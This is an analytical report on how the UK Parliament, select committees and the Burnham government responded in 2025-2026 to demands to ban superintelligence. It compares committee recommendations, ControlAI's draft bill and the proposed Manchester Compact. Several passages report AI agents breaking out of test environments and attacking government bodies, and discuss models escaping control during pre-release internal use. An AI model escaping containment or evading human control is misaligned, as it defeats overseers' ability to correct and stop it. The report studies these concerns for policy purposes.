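Parliament has voted on AI in relation to copyright. During the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, peers repeatedly supported Kidron's demand that AI companies disclose the copyrighted work they use. In the exchange republished by Parallel Parliament, she asked the Lords to insist on her amendment again, and the minister replied that the government could not prejudge its consultation. She did not win the disclosure rule, but the final act required ministers to publish reports on AI and copyright. The dispute had little to do with the safety of frontier models, but it showed that peers can delay a bill over AI and win a concession.

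### The routes that supporters left unused

Sobel introduced the ban by the route with the worst record, though he may not have had a better one available. A ballot place would have been better, but places are drawn at random. If all 650 MPs had entered the draw for 20 places, the 44 on ControlAI's list could have expected one or two, with about a one in four chance of getting none. A winner would also have had to choose superintelligence over every other cause they were lobbied on. There is no sign that any supporter used a ballot place for it.

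Nobody appears to have brought the ban forward in the Lords, where ControlAI had as many supporters on its list as in the Commons, and luck doesn't explain this. Holmes showed that a peer without government support could take an AI bill through every stage there. A bill like ControlAI's would attract far more opposition than his did, and would almost certainly fail in the Commons. But unlike Sobel's ten-minute speech, a second reading in the Lords would oblige a minister to respond to the bill's text and let peers who are lawyers or scientists find its mistakes.

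MPs could also have tried to amend the motion thanking the King for his speech in May, to regret the absence of an AI bill. The Speaker selects only a few such amendments, and Labour MPs can be suspended for supporting one. The party suspended seven, including McDonnell, for backing one on child benefits in July 2024. The Liberal Democrats, who have asked ministers where the AI bill is, choose the subject of debate on a few days each session. They could have used one of those days, at less risk, to force a vote on Labour's manifesto promise. Labour would probably have won, but its 25 signatories would have had to vote against their own request, stay away or rebel.

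The most promising route is an amendment in the Lords, where the government can lose votes, but a general ban on superintelligence would be hard to fit into a bill about the security of computer networks. The kill switch was probably about as close to a ban as supporters could get. The Regulating for Growth Bill may suit them better, because ministers want it to cover trials of AI products. Ministers were still "bringing forward" the bill in July 2026, so there was nothing to amend yet.

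## What select committees recommended

One parliamentary committee has recommended banning superintelligence, though neither House has voted on the subject. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked the government for a broad AI bill that would create a regulator and prohibit very powerful AI able to escape human control. Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law on frontier AI. It also called for new laws, but the measures in its summary do not include a general ban on superintelligence.

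A committee report is better evidence of considered opinion than a signature or a speech, because members question witnesses who disagree and then have to settle on one text across party lines. The two committees have 23 members in total: 13 Labour, five Conservatives, four Liberal Democrats and a crossbencher. But a committee agrees its report as a whole, so nobody can tell how much any one member cares about a particular paragraph.

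### What witnesses told the human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protects human rights from AI. It held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee's main concern was harm that AI already does. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

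On 17 December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from two American academics who disagreed about superintelligence. Its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records the exchange in a transcript that members and witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said AI companies could not control what they were building even if their motives were good. He said no company had published a rigorous explanation of how it would control a superintelligence, and he advised never creating one.

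Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked how anyone could stop the development of superintelligence. Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would. He suggested that governments ban development in the territory they control, and reuse the monitoring and international bans that already apply to weapons of mass destruction. Companies could still make billions from narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

Yampolskiy also proposed using training data to distinguish research on general superintelligence from research on specialised systems. A general superintelligence needs data about almost everything, while a system for biology might need only DNA sequences. But today's chatbots also learn from data about almost everything, so a rule based on data alone would outlaw products that millions of people use. Yampolskiy said his approach would at best delay the problem.

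Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, doubted that superintelligence was coming but did not rule it out. He wanted governments to watch for harms and respond quickly when they appear, because trying to predict them all could make them worse. He gave the example of AI companions, which some research finds psychologically dangerous and other research finds reduce suicidal thoughts among very lonely people. A regulator can correct mistakes of that kind afterwards, but could not do so with a system that nobody was able to switch off. Mollick treated that danger as a separate issue.

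Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, connected superintelligence to the committee's subject by asking about the right to life. He asked both witnesses to rate their worry from one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, but told members not to let his number discourage them from listening to "the 11s".

### The minister's evidence

Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. His only example was a set of conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

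Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than medicine, and argued that AISI's tests before release, combined with enforcement afterwards, were "an appropriate starting position". But AISI has no right to test anything, which became one of the committee's main complaints.

Narayan had just returned from an AI summit in India. He described the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the new focus on current harms, such as threats to child safety. He told Chi Onwurah, who was attending as a guest, that AI was not "some radically new magical thing". She replied that its effects were new even if the technology was not. By September his warnings to Parliament were much stronger.

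### A regulator and a ban

The committee published its report on 14 September, with 20 recommendations to the government. It found that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system. Responsibility therefore falls on the hospital or employer using the system, which may know little about how it works. Developers can also pass on their liability by contract. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block it if they think it too dangerous.

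The committee wants an AI bill that places heavier duties on riskier systems. Software that plans parties or helps with shopping would face few requirements. A system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy it, and every company in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent harm. A single independent regulator, set up by law, would write codes of practice, receive complaints and punish companies that broke the rules. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator could also take systems off the market.

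The bill would make some uses of AI illegal. The committee's examples are subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the misuse of profiling or biometric data. In a passage quoted by Rijo, the committee says the bill would also prohibit the "development and provision" of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risks causing widespread and very serious harm. The committee counts "the capacity to evade effective human control" as part of that harm.

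Because the recommendation covers development, a company could break the law before releasing anything. It also mentions general intelligence, which several leading companies say they are trying to build. The bill could be read as prohibiting all such systems or only those that risk serious harm. Under the second reading, which fits the wording better, a human-level system that reliably obeyed its operators would be legal. However, the committee left the exact list of prohibitions to a public consultation.

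Neither the report's summary nor the press notice mentions superintelligence. The notice, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier, but in the notice he talked about a regulator, proportionate rules and people's right to know when AI is making decisions about them.

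The recommendation comes from a committee with members from three parties, which gives it more authority than a backbencher's bill. Sobel may have influenced the wording, but it is unlikely that he simply wrote his bill into the report. Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, chaired both hearings described above, and Sobel is not listed as present at either. Alton also chaired the 9 September meeting at which the committee agreed the text, with ten members present.

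The committee has less authority on the technical questions. It concentrated on equality, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and presented the ban on superintelligence as a consequence of prohibiting AI that is incompatible with human rights. The argument is coherent, since a system that could kill large numbers of people plainly threatens the right to life, but it doesn't settle how a court or regulator would recognise such a system in advance.

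### Ten gaps in the law on frontier AI

The business committee worked much faster. It held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October 2026 and agreed a report within a month, though it could also draw on an April hearing about AI and work. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic began by explaining that they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials.

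Liam Byrne, the chair, said afterwards that Parliament could not leave companies free "to unleash dangers they cannot control". In the report published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified these gaps:

1. The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Nobody has a legal right of access to companies' models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what companies say about safety.
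4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on companies' own use of models before release.
5. Companies need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have too little means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

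The fourth gap is the most relevant to superintelligence. A company can give a model access to its internal computers, or use it to help build the next model, months before releasing it to customers. A system capable of escaping could do so during that time, so a test just before release, as in Labour's original plan, would come too late.

The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make them work. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese companies, which release increasingly capable open-weight models. A power to halt deployment would do little once thousands of people had downloaded a copy, so safeguards would have to apply before publication.

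The committee names loss of control, deliberate misuse and cyber-attacks among the risks, and mentions AI agents that have broken out of test environments. Its summary doesn't use the word "superintelligence". Its case for legislation depends on what today's models have done and how quickly they are improving, so a minister could accept it without believing that anyone will ever build a superintelligence.

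The committee thought five kinds of action might be needed together: specific laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse AI to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the broadest. It could cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen, but companies would not know exactly what it required until a regulator or court told them.

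### The reports and the proposed ban compared

The human rights committee's proposals are closer to Sobel's bill than the business committee's are. The table uses the text that ControlAI drafted for the bill.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law would cover | AI in general, with heavier duties for riskier systems | Mainly frontier AI, from training to release | Superintelligence and the work that might lead to it |
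| Who would enforce it | A new independent regulator | A body with legal powers that AISI lacks | The Home Secretary, who could delegate |
| When the powers would apply | During development, before release and in use | During training, before release and in use | From the start of development |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if it risks very serious harm | None among the ten gaps or five approaches | Yes, with up to life imprisonment |
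| International action | Ratify an existing human rights convention and join safety agreements | A new convention on AI safety | A duty to seek a worldwide prohibition |

Suppose a company in London discovers, while training a model, that the model can break out of its test environment. If the law filled the ten gaps the business committee identified, the company would have to report the escape, an outside body could inspect the model, and an authority could stop its deployment. The human rights committee's bill would also ban further development of the model if it were powerful enough to risk widespread harm. Under ControlAI's draft, the managers could go to prison if they had deliberately trained the model to hack or recklessly ignored a substantial risk of contributing to a superintelligence.

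A power to halt particular models can achieve some of what a ban would. It is also more flexible, because an authority can judge one system on the evidence and let the others continue. But somebody has to notice the danger in time and be willing to act, possibly against a company that ministers have spent years persuading to invest in Britain. A ban in law would leave less to that person's judgement.

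The committees' international proposals are also less ambitious than ControlAI's. The human rights committee wants Britain to ratify a Council of Europe convention that requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. Britain signed it about 18 months before Narayan gave evidence. He told Swayne that putting it into effect would take a great deal of work, but that he saw no significant obstacle.

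The business committee is asking for evidence on a convention on AI safety and security, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could eventually lead to a prohibition, but the committee has not yet said what the convention should contain. AI companies may support some kind of agreement. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee they would welcome more consistent rules between countries. Common rules would save the companies money, so their support is not evidence that they would accept a ban.

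### Why both committees wanted enforceable powers

Both committees objected to AISI's reliance on voluntary cooperation. The business committee added that nothing guarantees a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. MPs and peers who disagree about superintelligence can still support a body with power over developers, whether they worry about biased recruitment software or extinction.

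The business committee also had economic reasons to prefer regulation to a ban. It wants businesses to adopt AI widely, and cites estimates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It believes people will use AI only if they trust it, and that rules would create that trust. Britain could also sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries. A ban might also reassure the public, but a committee that oversees the business department was likely to start with measures that let companies keep selling their products.

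The committee also points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A regulator could at least set conditions for selling those models to British customers. This may be why the committee dealt with domestic rules first and left an international convention for later in its inquiry, though it doesn't give that reason.

Recommending a ban on superintelligence was a smaller step for the human rights committee than for one concerned with trade and growth. Human rights law already treats some acts as wrong whatever their benefits, and the EU's AI Act, which the committee considered a useful starting point for some of its proposals, prohibits certain uses of AI outright. The committee also did not have to draft the offence, so it could avoid the problems of definition that take up much of ControlAI's text.

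### Members who had signed the campaign statement

At least one member of the human rights committee, Swayne, was on ControlAI's list in May 2026. There may be others, since no one has published a comparison of the list with the membership of either committee. Sobel's support for a ban is clear from his bill. On the business committee, the Labour MP Chris Bloore put his name to Sobel's kill switch amendment. That is a more specific commitment than the statement, but it does not prove that he signed the statement.

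The list included only three Conservative MPs, two of whom were Swayne and Sir John Whittingdale, and one Liberal Democrat. At least two of the four opposition MPs on the business committee were therefore not on it. Their committee wants binding rules on frontier AI, so support for the statement's main request extends beyond its signatories.

Both committees could have reached their recommendations without ControlAI's campaign. The business committee heard from former AI company employees and from AISI, and had recent incidents to consider. According to the UK Parliament, the human rights committee's witnesses included privacy campaigners and a research director from LawZero, an AI safety organisation.

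### The government's replies

The government had until 14 November 2026, two months, to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but it missed the deadline. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complained to Burnham that no reply had appeared. The group posted the letter on 1 December, but it describes the committee's report as two months old, so they probably wrote it in mid-November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says the deadline passed "with no commitments". There is no sign that ministers had replied by early December.

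Governments often answer committees late, so the delay doesn't show that ministers will reject the report, but it means they have not had to respond formally to a cross-party recommendation to prohibit superintelligence. The letter called for a regulator, duties on developers, ratification of the convention and a ban on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights, but it did not mention superintelligence.

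Under the same two-month convention, the government's reply to the business committee would be due on 18 January 2027. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September, before the inquiry opened, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This does not commit ministers to any measure, but it does not rule out a regulator or a ban. On 30 November Byrne wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of his committee's principles in remarks to MPs that day, but the government has not yet said which of the committee's recommendations it accepts.

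## What the Burnham government has answered

Ministers rejected Alex Sobel's bill before he had introduced it. On 8 September 2026, Figueiredo reported that the government would not back a ban on superintelligence because it was not the "right approach". Ministers were instead "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

The phrase doesn't specify what the government thought was wrong with the bill. The government might have objected to the bill's aim, or only to using criminal law, or to Britain acting before other countries. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but on 15 September Stan reported that the government still did not consider it the right approach.

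The narrower measures were probably the ones ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, which deal with AI that essential services depend on. No minister seems to have confirmed this.

### Narayan's claim that a ban already exists

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave fuller reasons at Labour's autumn conference, where he told an audience that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), an article for the news site openDemocracy, reports his two reasons. Narayan said that Britain doesn't have the energy or data centres to build a superintelligence, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

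Neither ground amounts to a ban. A shortage of electricity and computers limits what companies can do today, but they could build more data centres, and ministers want them to invest in Britain.

The copyright argument is weaker still. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but a criminal prosecution is unlikely. The courts have hardly tested even the civil claim. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, then dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

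Copyright law also applies in the same way to harmless and dangerous AI systems, so it allows a company to train a dangerous one on data it has paid for. The Starmer government had planned to let developers use creative work unless the owner opted out, which would have removed most of the barrier Narayan was relying on.

Breese describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. She sees two competing priorities: preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI already does, for example to people's mental health. Pressure to prevent a catastrophe had grown after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies had failed to act responsibly, and after reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

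At the conference, Burnham and Narayan gave different impressions of how much remained to be done, though they did not contradict each other. Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and to develop a new global code. Narayan suggested that UK law already dealt with the most extreme risk. He sounded more worried in his statements to Parliament in September and October.

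### Burnham's speech to the United Nations

Burnham had set out the international half of his policy on 22 September, in his first speech to the UN General Assembly. He said Britain would act as an "honest broker" in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed for this role because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil.

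Burnham also said people should listen to the AI industry's own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. In January, Lord Leong had declined to recognise such a threat when Lord Fairfax asked him to. Burnham came closer to recognising it, though he presented it as the industry's warning rather than the government's own assessment.

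President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Burnham was also seeking cooperation on defence from Trump's government. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham's speech included a British-American partnership on AI in defence.

The day before the speech, Norway and Finland had launched a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before release. More than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Wingate (2026) reported on 22 September in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed. A government that wants to mediate between Washington and everyone else has a reason not to sign a declaration that Washington might resent. But ten weeks later Burnham made human control his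 own central principle, though he left out the mandatory measures.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

A letter from the government's own specialists changed its language. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is on the institute's website. The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. Sobel attended as chair of the human rights committee.

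In the first passage, reproduced in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the directors said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and did not know whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

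In the second passage, they concluded that on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that the harm could be significant. They repeated that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

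The two passages are connected. If a model does part of the research, its successor may arrive sooner and do more of it. Testers would then have less time for each model, and may also find the new one harder to understand if no person chose the changes. A safety method that worked on the last model could fail on the next before anyone notices. All of this could happen without superintelligence, which neither passage mentions.

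ControlAI has made much the same argument for prohibiting automated AI research, and its draft bill would punish such research with up to life in prison. The directors' letter supports ControlAI's view of the problem but doesn't show that a ban is right, because a government that accepted the whole letter could instead respond with inspections or a limit on how much research companies hand over to AI.

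Burnham was less cautious than his advisers. He told the committee that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and in a written statement that day he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He had other evidence from recent conversations with the heads of two leading AI companies. He also praised Rishi Sunak for setting up the institute, and told MPs he did not mean to alarm anybody or suggest that all was doom.

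### The evidence to the Liaison Committee

The hearing first covered a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that became apparent on Friday 27 November. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took services offline, there was no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data, and benefit payments continued. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

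Liam Byrne then asked about defences against such attacks and about AI that advances faster than people can make it safe. These are different problems, because criminals who use AI to break into a pensions department still control the AI, while the institute's letter was about people losing control. Burnham cited the attack as evidence that "something is changing", then turned to his announcement.

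Burnham wanted the session to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". It would be based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and would aim for an agreement that he called the Manchester Compact. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China and most other large economies. Burnham hopes that members will sign the compact at their summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

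*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. Burnham added details in his evidence, and the table combines both accounts.

| Guardrail | What Burnham proposed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Who decides when to step in, and whether a company must obey |
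| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and how quickly |
| Independent checks | Outside experts, possibly working inside AI companies, check how developers manage risks | Whether a company can refuse them entry |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it away from bad actors | Whether anyone may still publish a powerful model for others to download |

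The last guardrail could be stricter than it sounds. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham said developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors and not make them available to bad ones. Read literally, that rules out publishing dangerous open-weight models. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and China would have to agree to the text.

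The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries and invited AI companies to let it evaluate their models. He had spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. King Charles was also bringing people together on the subject.

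Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies had told him "intervention is needed", and that even they were worried about the acceleration. This suggests the companies might welcome some rules, but it doesn't commit them to these principles.

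That evening Downing Street published a further two-page letter from Burnham to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

Burnham announced one change to how government is organised, a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Responsibility for AI is divided between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and with the prime minister as chair, the committee could settle disputes between departments about how far regulation should go. Its stated purpose is both to unlock the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely, so the old disagreement over how to balance those aims will continue within the committee.

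The domestic measures announced on the same day were mostly about cyber-security. The Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

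### The promised AI bill in December 2026

When the committee also asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He gave no timetable. He said ministers could use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add some requirements, but acknowledged that the bill did not fully address AI's wider challenges.

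Burnham therefore neither renewed nor withdrew Labour's 2024 promise. Unlike the reasons earlier ministers gave for delay, his makes a British law depend on an event that Britain doesn't control.

The Burnham government set out its domestic AI policy on 20 November, when it replied, six days late, to the human rights committee's call for a dedicated AI law. Ministers emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter reports.

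In a July exchange in the Lords, republished by Westminster Brief, a viscount asked whether the new prime minister knew of and supported the policy of leaving most AI regulation to those bodies. The November reply suggests that he supports it, at least for now. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the institute's warning, because no existing regulator oversees the training of frontier models, the stage at which AI would be building AI.

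As of early December 2026, the promised AI bill has no text, consultation or date. If ministers wait for the summit in November 2027, they will have about 20 months before this Parliament must end in July 2029. That is enough time to pass a short bill, but it would be tight for one that began with a long consultation. Ministers would also have to fit the bill around everything else they wanted to finish before an election.

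### A principle, a duty and a ban

Keeping humans in control, making companies behave safely, and stopping anyone from building an uncontrollable machine are politically similar aims, but they are very different in law. News reports can make Burnham's announcement and the campaign's demands sound nearly the same.

Suppose AI agents at a laboratory in London are designing its next model, and the staff no longer understand why the agents' changes work. Under a principle of human control, Burnham could say that the company ought to stop until it understands them, but the company could treat this as advice and continue.

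Parliament could place an enforceable legal duty on the company to report what had happened, admit inspectors, and halt the work until it showed that staff could still shut the system down. The company could continue if it met those conditions, even if the resulting system was far more capable than any person.

Under a ban, no safety evidence would make it lawful to build the planned system if it met the legal definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft also prohibits automated AI research, so the laboratory might be breaking the law however weak its model was.

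Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control could justify a ban on building superintelligence. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and if that is true, the principle implies that nobody should build one. But a company that expects to solve the problem can accept the principle and keep building. Burnham has not said which view is right, and much of the principle's appeal comes from the fact that both sides can accept it.

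The draft bill would ban an AI powerful enough to defeat the armed forces, even if it obeyed every instruction. Burnham's first guardrail would allow such an AI, though the fourth might restrict who could use it.

### The answers to the campaign's demands

The table sets the government's position in early December against each demand in the campaign statement and the September letter.

| Demand | Where it appears | The government's answer |
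|---|---|---|
| Recognise superintelligence as a security threat | Both | Partly met: Burnham warned of losing control of AI, in more general terms |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Campaign statement | Unanswered: no date, and international principles come first |
| Support for the Sobel bill | September letter | Refused |
| A ban on building superintelligence in the UK | September letter | Refused, though Narayan says one exists in effect |
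| An international agreement pursued through the G20 | September letter | Partly met: Burnham is seeking one, but it would not prohibit superintelligence |
| A "coalition of the willing" | September letter | Unanswered |

Binding regulation is the hardest demand to classify. The statement asks for rules on the most powerful systems, whoever uses them. Ministers could say they have partly met this demand, because their amendment to the cyber bill may let them inspect AI companies that supply essential services, but Burnham said the bill was not enough. Although he has responded to the demand, he has neither met nor refused it, so "unanswered" seems the fairest description.

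The signatories of the September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he has made that his main goal for the year. At home, they did not get the prohibition they wanted. The guardrails would apply to any AI system and would let companies build systems of any power, as long as people could control them, outsiders could check them and bad actors could not get them.

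Unlike the G20, a coalition of the willing would let countries that want strict rules adopt them first and invite others to join, as the signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish declaration have begun to do. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help, which could start such a coalition, but so far he has chosen the G20.

Burnham has offered less in response to the campaign statement, although its request is more modest. It asks only for a law that Labour had already promised and that the government could pass with its own majority, but Burnham would not say when it will come. A promise to negotiate commits a prime minister to little at first, while a bill would require him to decide which companies it covers, what they must do and how to punish those that don't comply.

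### Whether an international agreement should come first

There is a serious case for Burnham's order. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a British act could not stop them from training a dangerous system in their own countries. If people lose control of AI anywhere, Britain will share the consequences. An agreement that covered those countries would therefore protect the public far better than even the strictest British law.

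Legislating first could also make agreement harder. Burnham wants to broker the agreement, but other governments might see him as one of the parties if Britain had already chosen its own rules. American companies might share less with AISI. A law passed in 2027 might need rewriting in 2028 to match the compact. Companies that operate in many countries would prefer to follow one set of rules from the beginning. Business Quarter notes that an agreement could eventually provide a common basis for national requirements.

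The main difficulty is Trump. In September he posted that the only guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News. The G20 makes decisions by consensus, so if British legislation has to wait for the G20, Trump, the leader most hostile to international rules, can delay it by refusing to sign. He might also agree to a text too weak for a later British bill to build on. Burnham's hope presumably rests on the companies' own worries and on Trump's acceptance of some oversight. In June Trump ordered the US government to examine new frontier models.

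Without a law, developers also don't have to follow the principles. Under the second guardrail, they are expected to be open about risks, but they could still withhold evidence, as Anthropic did in the case Byrne raised. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its redactions, since details of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. A law could have let a regulator read the full text in confidence, but for now the company decides what to disclose.

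A G20 declaration wouldn't change this by itself, because it has no legal force. Neither a declaration nor a Cabinet committee can give an inspector the right to enter a laboratory in London. Parliament would have to grant that right if Britain wanted the third guardrail to be binding. Burnham would then need a bill very similar to the one Peter Kyle described in 2024, which would have put the companies' existing promises into law.

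That narrow bill would also have been unlikely to clash with an agreement. Any agreement that includes independent checks will need somebody to carry them out, and Britain already has an institute that does this by consent. Passing such a bill in 2027 might even strengthen Burnham's position as host, since he would be asking others to do what Britain had already done. The argument for waiting is much stronger for a ban, because a ban in Britain alone would leave the public exposed to whatever foreign companies built.

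Burnham has left himself some room to change the order. He acknowledged on 30 November that AI may advance so quickly that governments need safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter. Barker also thinks Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. If it does, ministers will have to rely on the companies' consent or bring in a bill before the compact exists.

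## How far signatories went, and what the campaign caused

Signing ControlAI's statement takes one email. The parliamentary record shows which of the 88 MPs and peers ControlAI listed in May 2026 went on to ask about superintelligence, speak in a debate or put their names to legal text.

### Matching names to actions

The table places each action on the five-step scale of commitment, where signing the statement is step two.

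| Step | Action | People who took it | On ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signed the campaign statement | 88 | 88 |
| Varies | Asked one of the seven questions naming superintelligence | 5 identified | 5 |
| Varies | Spoke in the Lords debates of 8 or 29 January 2026 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | Called for a ban or moratorium in any of the four debates | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Signed the September letter | More than 70 | 4 of the 5 named in the press |
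| 4 | Backed the kill switch amendment (including Sobel, who proposed it) | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | Introduced the bill to ban superintelligence | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Voted on a ban | 0 | 0 |

Not counting the letter, 23 of the 88, about a quarter, took at least one of these further actions. The true figure is higher. For example, Anneliese Dodds and Viscount Colville pressed ministers about regulation on other occasions, and Lord Alton chaired the meeting at which the human rights committee agreed to recommend a ban. Two other members of that committee, Sobel and Sir Desmond Swayne, are also on the list, as is Chris Bloore of the business committee.

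Signatories were much more active than their colleagues. A quarter of the 44 peers on the list spoke in the January debates, compared with just over 1% of the roughly 700 other peers. Nine of the 44 MPs who signed backed the kill switch, compared with three of the other 606.

These differences don't show that signing made anyone more active. ControlAI helped to prepare both January debates and worked on the amendment, so its supporters were the obvious people to invite. The list also has no signing dates, so some of the peers may have signed after speaking.

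Signatories also asked for different things. Six of the 11 who spoke in January wanted a ban or moratorium. Viscount Camrose, whom ControlAI features at the top of its page, asked for an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Of the nine speakers not on the list, only Lord Strasburger supported a moratorium.

Some of the most important work came from people who are not on the list of signatories. Iqbal Mohamed opened the Commons debate in December 2025, Liam Byrne's committee identified ten gaps in the law on frontier AI, and Lord Holmes twice introduced a general AI bill.

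The matching has several gaps:

- The list is from May 2026 and leaves out five of the 93 Westminster supporters whom ControlAI had reported.
- Two of the seven people who asked about superintelligence are unidentified, one in each House.
- The names of the MPs who sponsored Sobel's bill with him are missing from the press reports, and UK Parliament's agenda for the day gives only his constituency.
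- Only five of the letter's signatories are known.

The missing names matter most for the Commons, because knowing who the sponsors and the letter's signatories were would show how many MPs had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban.

### Alex Sobel

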